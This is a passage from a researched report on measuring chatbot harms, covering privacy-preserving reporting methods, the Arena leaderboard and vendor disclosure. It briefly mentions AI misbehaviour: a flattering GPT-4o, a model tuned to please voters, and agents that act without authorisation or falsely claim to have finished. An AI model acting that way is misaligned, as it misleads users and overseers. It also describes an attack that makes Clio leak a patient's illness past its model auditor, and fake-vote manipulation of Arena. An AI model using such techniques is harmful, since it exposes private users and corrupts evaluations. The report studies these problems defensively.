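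Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the opening bid of $10 million. The company was one day old when Character.AI chose it, as Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on a name. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. According to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026), the deal required a court order allowing the chats to move without asking users again, and the deal's privacy promises would end at closing. Forty-two attorneys general objected. The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), which cites North Carolina's attorney general.

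Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). Character.AI denies selling data to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it says the new owner will keep the app running and receive chat histories so that people can still open their accounts, but no accounts of under-18 users will transfer. The sale still needs a judge's approval, and the hearing is on December 7 and 8.

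People who confided in one company would have their conversations held by another that they did not choose, though the buyer may well run the app exactly as before. The exclusion of minors also covers only those whose age Character.AI knows.

The operator of a reputation system can run out of money, as many outside auditors of AI have. A buyer and a judge might then decide how far its promise of confidentiality holds. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping little data that could be sold. Once staff have checked a report, they can delete the conversation and keep only coded answers such as the product, date and kind of fault.

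Several methods limit what the operator holds or publishes. They require different amounts of trust in the operator, ranging from methods where it reads everything people send to methods where it never learns anyone's true answer.

### Consent and redaction

In 2015 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began publishing people's own descriptions of their problems with banks and lenders. It published a description only if the person had ticked a box to agree, and it first replaced names, account numbers and similar details with X's. For these complaints it showed only the first three digits of the ZIP code. Other people's complaints appeared without a description.

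This works fairly well for a dispute about a late fee. The blood-clot report would read something like "On XX/XX/XXXX I asked Chatbot A whether pain in my calf after a flight from XXXX could wait until Monday". A stranger couldn't identify her from that, but a colleague might. Removing the flight would protect her better but would also remove the detail that made the chatbot's answer dangerous.

Redaction suits short accounts that people write for publication but works poorly on raw conversations, because people write those without other readers in mind. The operator should show the reporter the edited text before asking her to agree to publish it, since she knows better than any software which details her acquaintances would recognise.

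#### Donated conversations

Some harms are visible only over a long conversation history. Adler could analyse Allan Brooks's delusion because Brooks gave him the transcripts. An operator could ask other people for their transcripts, but their consent would be weaker than it looks.

Few donors remember what they typed months ago, and few will reread thousands of messages before donating them. The median donor in Zaman and Garimella's study had revealed something personal within the first 14% of their chat history. Donors are also unlikely to guess what a model can infer from messages that seem harmless, and they cannot consent on behalf of other people they discussed, such as a sister going through a divorce.

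Consent is also hard to withdraw once a collection is public. WildChat holds about a million conversations that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Sensitive conversations have since been removed from it (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, *CLIOPATRA*, 2026), but nobody can remove them from the copies that people had already downloaded.

*The Prompt Is Not the Query* recommends following the example of ShareLM, a browser plugin that lets people look through their conversations and delete any they want to keep private before sharing the rest. An operator could go further by asking for one conversation instead of a whole account and showing the donor what a model infers from it. Researchers could study the donated text on the operator's computers without taking copies away.

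Donors are volunteers, so their histories can show how a harm develops but not how common it is.

### Grouping conversations with a model

A vendor can study every conversation it holds without anybody reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works in six steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out identifying details.
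2. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and puts answers with similar numbers into the same group.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again leaving out private information.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.
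6. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that staff can explore on a map.

The question about the sore calf might be summarized as "the user asked whether leg pain after travel needed urgent care". That summary would then be grouped with hundreds of similar ones under a title such as "Decide whether symptoms need a doctor".

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups of conversations contained private information. They defined private information broadly enough to include details about a village of 100 people. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

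Clio's designers could not guarantee privacy mathematically, because Clio publishes free text and nobody can easily calculate how much a sentence reveals. They instead used several imperfect safeguards in sequence, hoping each would catch what the others missed.

#### Opening the tool to outsiders

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) each used it to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams wrote the questions and Anthropic ran them, so no outsider saw the conversations. Stanford's team found, for example, that in more than half of the conversations people handed over consequential work, such as legal or financial questions.

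Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave them to a privacy team at Imperial College London, which had two weeks to try to identify someone. The team identified no one, but it linked one group to a popular open-source program because the group's description repeated some of the program's wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

The tool is much better at describing what people use a chatbot for than at counting the chatbot's failures. Anthropic warns the researchers that if Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one. It may label a correct answer "overconfidence" because the answer contained no hedging. Tamkin and colleagues had checked the tool's accuracy only in identifying conversation topics, not in judging how well Claude behaved. Anthropic therefore strongly advises against using the tool's groups of conversations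 to measure how common a harm is. It recommends instead sorting conversations into fixed categories that include "nothing notable".

The researchers also could not read the conversations behind a strange result. They tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. But WildChat contains more casual use, and some questions that had worked there gave misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford team's questions because its wording had probably produced false descriptions.

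#### An attack on Clio

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an outsider could make a system like Clio reveal one person's illness. They ran their own copy on 1,000 public conversations plus conversations from invented patients. The simulated attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the collection.

From those three facts alone, a language model guessed the right illness for 22 of 100 patients. When the model also had Clio's output, it got 39 right with Clio running on Claude models. A cautious version of the attack, which named an illness only when Clio's output contained one that fitted, named one for 17 patients and was right every time. When Clio ran on the model family that protected patients least, the cautious attack named an illness for 65 patients and was nearly always right.

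The final check, a model acting as Clio's privacy auditor, rejected none of 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted an illness, and it gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that age and gender were common facts.

Larger collections were safer. With 100,000 conversations, the cautious attack succeeded against only 2% of patients when Clio ran on Claude models, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. The company doesn't reveal which period a study covers until afterwards, and an attacker's conversations would have to survive random sampling from a huge amount of traffic and then a staff review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance,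 and that the Imperial audit did not consider such an attacker.

Anthropic's argument is plausible for a vendor with millions of users but much weaker for the operator of a reputation system, who invites strangers to send in text and uses all of it. The operator should count only reporters with proof of use towards a minimum group size, because otherwise one person could supply all but one of a group's reports.

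### Adding noise to totals

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published figure can reveal about any one person. A number, ε (epsilon), sets the limit, and smaller values are stricter. A method has differential privacy at ε if including or leaving out one person's report changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. That factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and 1.1 at ε = 0.1.

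Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that the woman reported her chatbot. At ε = 1, the published figures can justify raising his estimate to at most about 23%, whatever they show and whatever else he knows. At ε = 0.1, the limit is about 11%.

To publish a count this way, the operator adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. If each person can change the count by at most one, the noise needs a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 0.1. For the two invented assistants, which received 20 and 8 reports of harmful medical advice, this gives:

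| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Chance that B appears to have more reports than A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 20 | 8 | None |
| Published at ε = 1 (95% range) | 17 to 23 | 5 to 11 | Less than 1 in 40,000 |
| Published at ε = 0.1 (95% range) | −10 to 50 | −22 to 38 | 24% |

At ε = 1, the noise barely changes the counts. At ε = 0.1, it hides both counts and may make the published number of complaints negative.

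The random survey of 20,000 users of each assistant, which found 20 cases of harm for A and 40 for B, was better evidence than these counts. A's figure of 20 already has a standard error of about 4.5 because of chance in who answers. Adding noise at ε = 1 raises that to only 4.7. At ε = 0.1 the error would be 14.8, more than three times as large, and the survey could no longer distinguish A from B.

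If one person can file ten reports, the noise has to be ten times as large to give the same privacy guarantee, so the operator needs to limit reports per person. Publishing the same total again with fresh noise weakens the guarantee, because readers can average the versions. After 100 releases at ε = 1, the average would typically be within 0.14 of the true count, so the operator should draw the noise once and reprint the same figure.

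Privacy loss also adds up across breakdowns. If the operator publishes separate tables by version, by age and by kind of use, each at ε = 1, a person who appears in all three is protected only at ε = 3, which means their data could change the probability of a given set of published results by a factor of up to about 20. So the operator should choose a few tables at the start instead of adding more on request.

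People still have to trust the operator under this method, because the operator holds the true reports. The noise protects people from readers of the published figures, but not from a hacker, a court or a buyer who obtains the reports.

### Formal guarantees for chatbot logs

Since 2025 researchers have tried to give Clio-like tools the same kind of guarantee. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a system from Google Research, groups conversations with a clustering method that adds noise. It then extracts keywords from each group using noisy counts and builds the group's summary from those keywords.

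Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania at ε = 25. When the attacker named an illness, it was right 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the model family, compared with 100% against Clio. Accuracy was lower partly because the noise can put an unrelated disease into a summary, which protects the patient but misleads readers about what the group discussed. At ε = 50, the attacker was right 58% to 100% of the time.

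Both settings are very weak, and Annamalai and colleagues chose them mainly to compare Urania with Clio's auditor. At ε = 25 the formal limit is a factor of about 70 billion, so most of the protection they observed came from how the system behaves in practice rather than from the guarantee. Even at these settings, Urania loses a lot of accuracy by several measures, including how many of the data's topics its summaries cover.

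If the operator doesn't fix the list of topics in advance, publishing a topic can reveal that somebody raised it. A standard remedy is to publish a topic only if its noisy count passes a threshold. At ε = 1, the threshold has to be about 12 to keep the chance of exposing a topic that only one person raised below 1 in 100,000. A topic with A's 20 reports would almost always appear, but one with B's 8 would appear about 1% of the time. If "harmful medical advice" is already on a fixed list, the operator can publish a noisy count for it however few reports there are. Fixed lists therefore preserve small counts much better than thresholds do, but only for problems that somebody foresaw.

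*CALLIOPE* (October 2026) produces summaries with a formal privacy guarantee without using embeddings. Its guarantee, like Urania's, covers only one conversation at a time. Someone who discussed her illness in 30 conversations, each protected at ε = 1, could have protection as weak as ε = 30 for the illness itself, which is almost none. *CALLIOPE* leaves open how useful the summaries would be if the guarantee covered a person's whole history. The system also works on a fixed batch of conversations, and how to update it as new topics appear without using up the privacy allowance is unsolved. This is a serious gap for a reputation signal, because new topics often concern new faults.

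### Adding up answers nobody can read

Secure aggregation lets an operator learn a total without seeing the individual answers. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cem each report whether a chatbot harmed them, using 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to their answer and the other subtracts. If a person's final result is negative, they add 100s until it is positive. Everyone then sends only the last two digits of their result.

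| | Answer | Ann and Ben's secret, 37 | Ann and Cem's secret, 52 | Ben and Cem's secret, 81 | Sent to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | +37 | +52 | | 90 |
| Ben | 0 | −37 | | +81 | 44 |
| Cem | 1 | | −52 | −81 | 68 |

The operator adds 90, 44 and 68 to get 202 and keeps the last two digits, 02, which means two people said yes. Each of the three numbers looks random, so a court could demand the operator's records and learn nothing about Ann.

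With thousands of people, some phones will go offline halfway, leaving secrets that don't cancel. Each phone can instead split its answer between two organisations. Ann's 1 could become 73 for the operator and 28 for a university, since 73 + 28 = 101 and only the last two digits count. Each organisation adds up the numbers it receives, and only the two sums together reveal the overall total. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google used this approach to collect statistics from contact-warning apps in the US. It protects people as long as the two organisations do not pool their records.

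The total can still reveal one person's answer. If the count of yes answers is 2 on Monday and 3 on Tuesday, anyone who knows that only Dora answered in between can tell that she said yes. So the operator should combine secure aggregation with noise, which the two organisations can each add before publishing.

A bigger drawback for a reputation system is that nobody can read the reports. The operator cannot ask a physician whether the advice was wrong, or notice that fifty answers came from one vendor's office. It can limit how often each person answers by requiring a monthly token, but it cannot verify the answers.

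### Coin flips on the user's phone

Randomised response protects people even if they trust nobody. Stanley Warner, a statistician, proposed it in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. The user's phone flips a coin and sends her true answer if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the phone flips again and sends "yes" for heads or "no" for tails.

A user the chatbot harmed therefore sends "yes" 75% of the time, and everyone else sends it 25% of the time. She can say the coin produced her answer. The ratio of 75 to 25 is 3, so the method satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The operator estimates the rate of harm by subtracting 25 percentage points from the share of "yes" answers and doubling the result.

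Suppose all of A's 1,000,000 users answer. The 1,000 harmed users send about 750 "yes" answers and the other 999,000 send about 249,750, for a total of about 250,500. If no one had been harmed, the total would have been about 250,000. But the coin flips give the total a standard deviation of about 433, so an excess of 500 could easily be due to chance.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
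| Users who answer | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| True rate of harm | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Standard error from the coin flips | 0.09 percentage points | 0.14 percentage points |

B's true rate is 0.1 points higher than A's, but the error in the difference is about 0.16 points, so the operator could not tell which assistant was worse even if every user took part. Measuring A's rate to within about 0.01 points would take 75 million users. An operator that held the true answers could give people almost the same protection by adding noise of about 1.4 to the total, with almost no loss of accuracy. The coin flips produce an error of about 870 people for A, but users don't have to trust the operator.

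This loss of precision matters little for common experiences. If 20% of A's users had to redo a chatbot's work in the past month, the estimate from the same coin flips would fall between 19.8% and 20.2%. Even with a sample of 20,000, the range would be about 18.7% to 21.3%.

### When privacy protects the vendor

Vendors can also use privacy as an excuse to publish nothing. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that vendors face competitive pressure to keep usage data to themselves even when releasing it would serve the public. A vendor that refuses to share complaints may be protecting its users, its market share or both, and outsiders cannot tell which.

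Privacy rules can also hide faults from the vendor. Anthropic's limits on reading conversations slowed its engineers' search for the three bugs of 2025. Minimum group sizes similarly hide faults from the public. A minimum of 50 would have removed both A's 20 reports and B's 8, and every increase in the minimum hides more rare harms. Anthropic does not apply these minimums when it uses Clio to look for people who abuse its products, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. So a vendor can see rare events that its published summaries leave out.

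The best reply to a vendor that cites privacy is to separate conversations from counts. A conversation about an illness can seriously harm the user if it leaks, so the vendor has good reason to withhold it. But the number of people who asked medical questions last month is in the thousands or millions, and adding noise of 1.4 would protect each of them without noticeably changing the total. The same applies to the number of users of each version and the number of thumbs-down ratings in each category. If the vendor refuses to publish such a figure, an outsider can ask why it could not add noise.

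Adding noise to published totals protects users' privacy but not trade secrets, and a vendor may reasonably say that its user numbers are confidential. The totals are also accurate only if the conversations were sorted correctly, which outsiders cannot check without reading some of them. To allow this check, a vendor could ask a random sample of users for permission to show a few of their conversations to an independent physician. Some would refuse, and they might be the users with the worst experiences, so the operator should publish how many refused.

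### Which method suits which harm

| Kind of harm | Example | Method | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and minor | Having to redo the chatbot's work | Randomised response on the phone | Any detail about what went wrong |
| Fairly common but embarrassing | Feeling worse after confiding in a chatbot | Secure aggregation with noise | Checking individual answers |
| Rare, serious and foreseen | Harmful medical advice | A survey in confidence, with noise at about ε = 1 on the totals | Little accuracy, but people must trust the operator |
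| Rare and unforeseen | An AI scribe inventing a drug habit | Written reports that staff read, published only with consent and after redaction | Any estimate of how common it is |
| Slow, over many conversations | A growing delusion | Donated histories that researchers can read but not copy | Typical users, because donors are volunteers |
| A change in what people use a chatbot for | More people asking about symptoms | Grouping by a model, with minimum group sizes | Rare uses, and a formal guarantee |

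## Ranking models by blind public votes

Arena is a website where people hold new conversations with AI models in order to judge them, whereas surveys, reports and donated transcripts rely on conversations people had in private. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena. A visitor types any question and gets answers from two models, labelled Model A and Model B. She can continue the conversation before she picks the better model, calls it a tie or marks both as bad. The site names the models only after she votes.

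This design solves several problems. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena's voters, points out that voters can't judge a model by its reputation, that a large public judges the same models for months, and that many of those models stay unchanged during that time. The site also picks the two models, so visitors with a grudge against a model can't choose to rate it.

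### How votes become scores

Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952, which gives each AI model one score and treats the gap between two scores as a prediction. If models *a* and *b* have scores *s*ₐ and *s*_b, the chance that *a* wins a vote between them is

1 / (1 + 10^((*s*_b − *s*ₐ)/400)).

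A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats model C in 75 of 100, which is odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 4.5 to 1, so A should beat C in about 82 of 100 votes, even if no voter has compared them. If voters do compare them and A wins only 70 of 100, no three scores fit all the results exactly, so a computer finds the scores that make the 300 votes most likely. These are 1,188 for A, 1,150 for B and 1,000 for C. Only the gaps between scores matter, so the 1,000 is arbitrary.

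| Pair | Actual wins in 100 votes | Wins the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 55 |
| B against C | 75 | 70 |
| A against C | 70 | 75 |

On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its main text leaderboard, based on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520. With a 7-point lead, Carbon should win about 51 of 100 votes against Argon, so someone choosing a chatbot can mostly ignore the order of the top few models. The fifteenth model, 34 points behind Carbon, should win 45 of 100 votes against it, and Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, should win 22.

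Small gaps are also hard to measure. Distinguishing a 7-point lead from chance would take about 9,500 votes between Carbon and Argon. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes from an Arena dataset swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Those two were practically tied, so the swap doesn't mean the whole ranking was arbitrary.

Scores can't all rise over time the way star ratings do, because one model's win is another's loss. But they also can't show whether any of the models is good enough. If every chatbot began to miss blood clots equally often, the ranking would stay the same. Voters can choose "both are bad", but Bradley-Terry scoring can only count that as a tie. Arena could publish how often each model's answers get that vote.

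### Keeping the best of several scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of Arena. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI vendor that competes on the leaderboard. They audited about two million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that Arena let vendors privately test unnamed versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they released. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions on the main site before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested 10. They found no private testing by academic laboratories.

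Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result even when the versions are identical. One roll of a die averages 3.5, but the better of two rolls averages about 4.5, and no die has improved. Every Arena score similarly contains some luck. Near a 50% win rate, one extra win in 100 adds about 7 points. After 1,000 votes, chance typically moves the win rate by 1.6 percentage points, or 11 points of score. After 3,000 votes it moves the score by about 6. Multiplying these figures by the average of the highest of *N* random draws gives the expected inflation:

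| Identical copies tested | Best score too high by, after 1,000 votes each | Best score too high by, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Thirteen points would have lifted the eleventh model on the November 2026 list to fifth.

Singh and colleagues estimate a larger effect, but their simulation results are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation's result depends on how much the versions differ, a number the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. It adds that the gain fades as new people vote after the release, and the arithmetic supports this. If 27 copies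 had 3,000 votes each and the winner then collected another 3,000, its inflation would halve to about 6 points, and after 27,000 new votes it would be about 1. The inflation is therefore greatest in the first days after a launch, when the press reports the score.

Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that both scores were within the normal margin of error. That is true, and a vendor benefits from that error when it keeps the higher of two scores.

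Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. A vendor that picks the higher-scoring version has probably found one that voters really prefer, and LMArena argues that helping vendors do this is good. It benefits users to the extent that their preferences match those of Arena's voters.

#### Unequal access to votes

LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any vendor could submit as many versions as LMArena had room to test, and it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025. Vendors also differed in how much data they got from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) received 29.7% between them. On some days a Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of all votes, while models from Reka,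 a start-up, never exceeded 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

The two sides' figures for open models differ mostly because they defined the category differently. Singh and colleagues counted 8.9% for fully open-source models, and LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9%. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models to the 8.9% gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

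Access to the data matters if vendors can train on it. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of difficult questions taken from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how people would vote. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its results had closely matched Arena's rankings. The experiment suggests that a model can get better at Arena without getting much better at other tasks, but it doesn't prove that any vendor climbed the leaderboard this way.

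### Buying a higher rank with fake votes

Hiding the models' names protects the vote only if voters can't tell which model wrote an answer. Models have recognisable habits of wording, and *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that a simple program could use word frequencies to tell, with about 95% accuracy, whether a chosen model had written an answer. An attacker could then vote for that model whenever it appeared.

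In simulations on past votes, moving a leading model by a place or two usually took between a few hundred and a couple of thousand fake votes, and lifting one from fifth to first took about 3,100. The attacker would also have to send about 60 prompts for every vote, because the site rarely offers the target model. That is far more work than manipulating the registries of AI agents, where one rating could be enough, but it would still be cheap for a company whose launch depends on the result.

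The researchers told Arena in August 2024 and worked on defences with its staff. Arena already blocked bots, limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users, and it was adding logins and tests to tell humans from programs. It knew of no real attempt at manipulation at the time. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena tightened its filters in July 2025, dropping about 10% of votes for prompts that were too repetitive and under 4% for prompts that tried to make a model reveal its name. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns.

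These filters should stop a crude Sybil attack, but outsiders can't easily check them. The votes Arena publishes don't identify the voters, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* notes, so outsiders can't tell whether a hundred votes came from a hundred people. Publishing a random code for each voter would allow that check, but it would reduce privacy somewhat if the code linked many of one person's prompts.

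### What voters reward

Surge AI argues that Arena's voters skim two answers for a couple of seconds and pick the longer, better formatted and more confident one. Its staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the winning answer claimed that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the round pan has little more than half the area.

If Surge AI's judgments were right, those votes would be no better than coin flips as a guide to accuracy. But Surge AI isn't neutral. Its own benchmarks help it sell data and evaluations, according to *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Votes also can't be pure noise, or small models would score as well as large ones. Researchers with nothing to sell make a milder version of this complaint. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies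 that voting favours answers that seem helpful and does little to enforce accuracy, honesty or safety.

The best-known example is Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025 Meta entered a version on Arena that it had tuned to please human judges, not the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. Surge AI reports that the tuned version, when asked what time it was, replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis. In the sample scores published with LMArena's ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, this version is slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in November 2026 the downloadable version was 99 places behind that model. Some of the difference may come from the way Arena now adjusts scores for style.

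Arena makes this adjustment inside the Bradley-Terry calculation, according to its *FAQ*. Suppose that between two equally good models, the one with the longer answer wins 60 of 100 votes, an advantage worth 70 points. The calculation estimates this advantage from all the votes and attributes it to length instead of to the model that writes longer answers. This works for features that a program can count, such as length or formatting. It doesn't help with the cake pan example, because a false sentence can be as long as a true one.

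### Arena in late 2026

Arena is now a company owned by its founders and investors. It raised $150 million in January 2026 and $200 million in October, at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The October round was led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, which has invested in Anthropic, and Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, so Arena ranks products that some of its owners profit from.

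Arena's income comes largely from the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling detailed analyses of how models perform with its voters, and by June 2026 it had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Its customers, which include AI vendors and other businesses, pay by volume, according to Sacra, so Arena earns more when vendors test more. When it launched the service, LMArena promised to judge all models by the same method whether or not their makers were customers. Nobody has shown that a payment changed a rank, but the cap on private testing that Singh and colleagues had asked for would probably now reduce Arena's revenue.

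Arena has adopted some of the reforms they proposed:

| What Singh and colleagues asked for | Arena's rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Not adopted. The vendor gets the scores of unreleased versions privately |
| At most about three private versions at a time per vendor | Not adopted. Vendors may test several, as far as capacity allows |
| A full list of retired models | Adopted |
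| Show models to voters more evenly | Partly adopted. Most public models have equal chances, but new and leading ones appear more often, and the calculation corrects for this |

Arena's current rules are in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026. A public model needs at least 1,000 votes before it is listed, and its vendor can't stop the test once it has begun. Since September 2025, if a vendor has tested a model privately before releasing it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This removes most of the inflation that comes from picking the luckiest version to release. But the public still doesn't know how many versions a vendor tried, and the vendor still receives conversations from the tests, which it can use to improve its models.

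#### Measuring behaviour instead of opinions

Arena has begun to rank models by what they do as well as by votes. Since June 2026 it has had a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as building a website, based on signs such as whether people download the resulting files or have to ask again. In October it added an Alignment Index, which measures how often an agent does something unauthorised, attributes a statement to the wrong source or falsely claims to have finished. In the first results, several OpenAI models were near the top and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

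These measures can catch failures that a voter would miss, but it is hard to choose what to count. One of Arena's scores measured how well a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made many mistakes had many chances to score and a model that made none earned no credit. Arena changed the formula in September 2026, and in October it corrected a similar flaw in its measure of command-line errors. It announced and explained both changes, and any operator that revises its formula should do the same.

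### What a blind vote leaves out

If the woman with the sore calf had asked her question on Arena, she would have voted within minutes, so her vote would have had the same weakness as an instant thumbs-up. Arena has ranked models separately on medical and healthcare questions since November 2025, but the voters aren't necessarily doctors.

GPT-4o's flattery would probably have done well in blind votes too, since OpenAI's test users had liked it. A delusion that takes weeks to build can't appear in a single comparison of answers from two anonymous models. Since March 2026, Arena has tried to get closer to ordinary use by turning 10% of its one-model chats into blind comparisons partway through. These conversations are longer and harder, but people favoured the answer on the left and the company whose model they had already been using, so Arena had to correct for both biases.

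People also submit only prompts they are willing to type into a public site that shares conversations with vendors, so few will ask about something as private as their divorce. In November 2026, Arena (2026) counted 3,086,586 votes on software and IT questions, a third of all text votes. The site also compares models, while people use products that add their own memory, instructions and settings. Routing errors like Claude's in 2025 might never show up on Arena if Arena's requests took a different path.

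Votes also seem to be becoming less able to distinguish strong models in everyday chat, perhaps because people asking ordinary questions don't notice or need the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the list in February 2026, scored 1,503 in November with high effort, while the newer and much more expensive Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,502.

### Ranking models by how much people use them

OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many vendors' models through one account, publishes a ranking based on usage instead of opinions. It counts how much text each model processes, measured in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. People who keep paying for a model after trying others presumably find it worth the price. The count also includes private work that nobody would type into Arena, and users don't have to publish a conversation or remember to submit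 a rating.

A ranking by tokens can place a model with few users above one with many. Suppose 100,000 users each ask one model ten questions a week, at 500 tokens a question, for a total of 500 million tokens. Suppose also that 100 programmers each run one agent session a week with a second model. An agent rereads its files and earlier steps each time it acts, so a session of 200 steps at 50,000 tokens each uses 10 million tokens, and the 100 sessions use a billion. The second model ranks higher with a thousandth as many users.

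Price also affects the ranking, because a free trial can push a model up the list for a week. Often the user hasn't chosen the model. If the developer of a popular app switches its default, millions of requests move at once, and the app's users may not know. OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy straight from a vendor, so a model's share of OpenRouter's traffic isn't its share of the market. A vendor could also inflate its count by buying its own tokens, and most of the money would come back to it.

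Heavy use is weak evidence of quality where users can't judge the answers. A sudden fall in use is more informative. If developers abandoned a model in the week after an update while its price stayed the same, an operator would have good reason to look for a fault. Usage counts could also help turn failure reports into rates. If OpenRouter published the number of requests for each model and its customers reported failures, an operator could calculate reports per million requests without asking the vendors, though only for OpenRouter's customers.

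## Vendors' incentives and access to their data

OpenRouter can count the requests that pass through it, but most people use a chatbot through the vendor's own app, and only the vendor knows how often. The vendor's usage logs, which record conversations and user behaviour, already contain much of what an operator has to estimate. The vendor of the chatbot that advised the woman with the sore calf has her question, the answer, the exact version that wrote it, the better answer she got on Monday and her thumbs-down. It doesn't know about the blood clot unless she mentioned it.

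| What the vendor has | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of users of each version, and what they use it for | Turn reports into rates |
| Thumbs ratings and messages to customer support | See how many complaints never reach the operator |
| The date of every change, announced or not | Match a rise in complaints to an update |
| The conversations | Have experts check answers that users couldn't judge |
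| How often people repeat a question or stop using the product | Notice disappointment that nobody reported |

### Why a good vendor should want to publish

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers will reveal their quality even if no law requires it, because buyers should treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose five vendors' chatbots give harmful advice to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 of every 10,000 users. If no vendor publishes its rate, people assume each has the average, 6, so the vendors with 2 and 4 gain by publishing. The remaining three average 8, so the vendor with 6 publishes too. The last two average 9, so the vendor with 8 also publishes. Only the worst vendor stays silent, and people can infer that it is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling.

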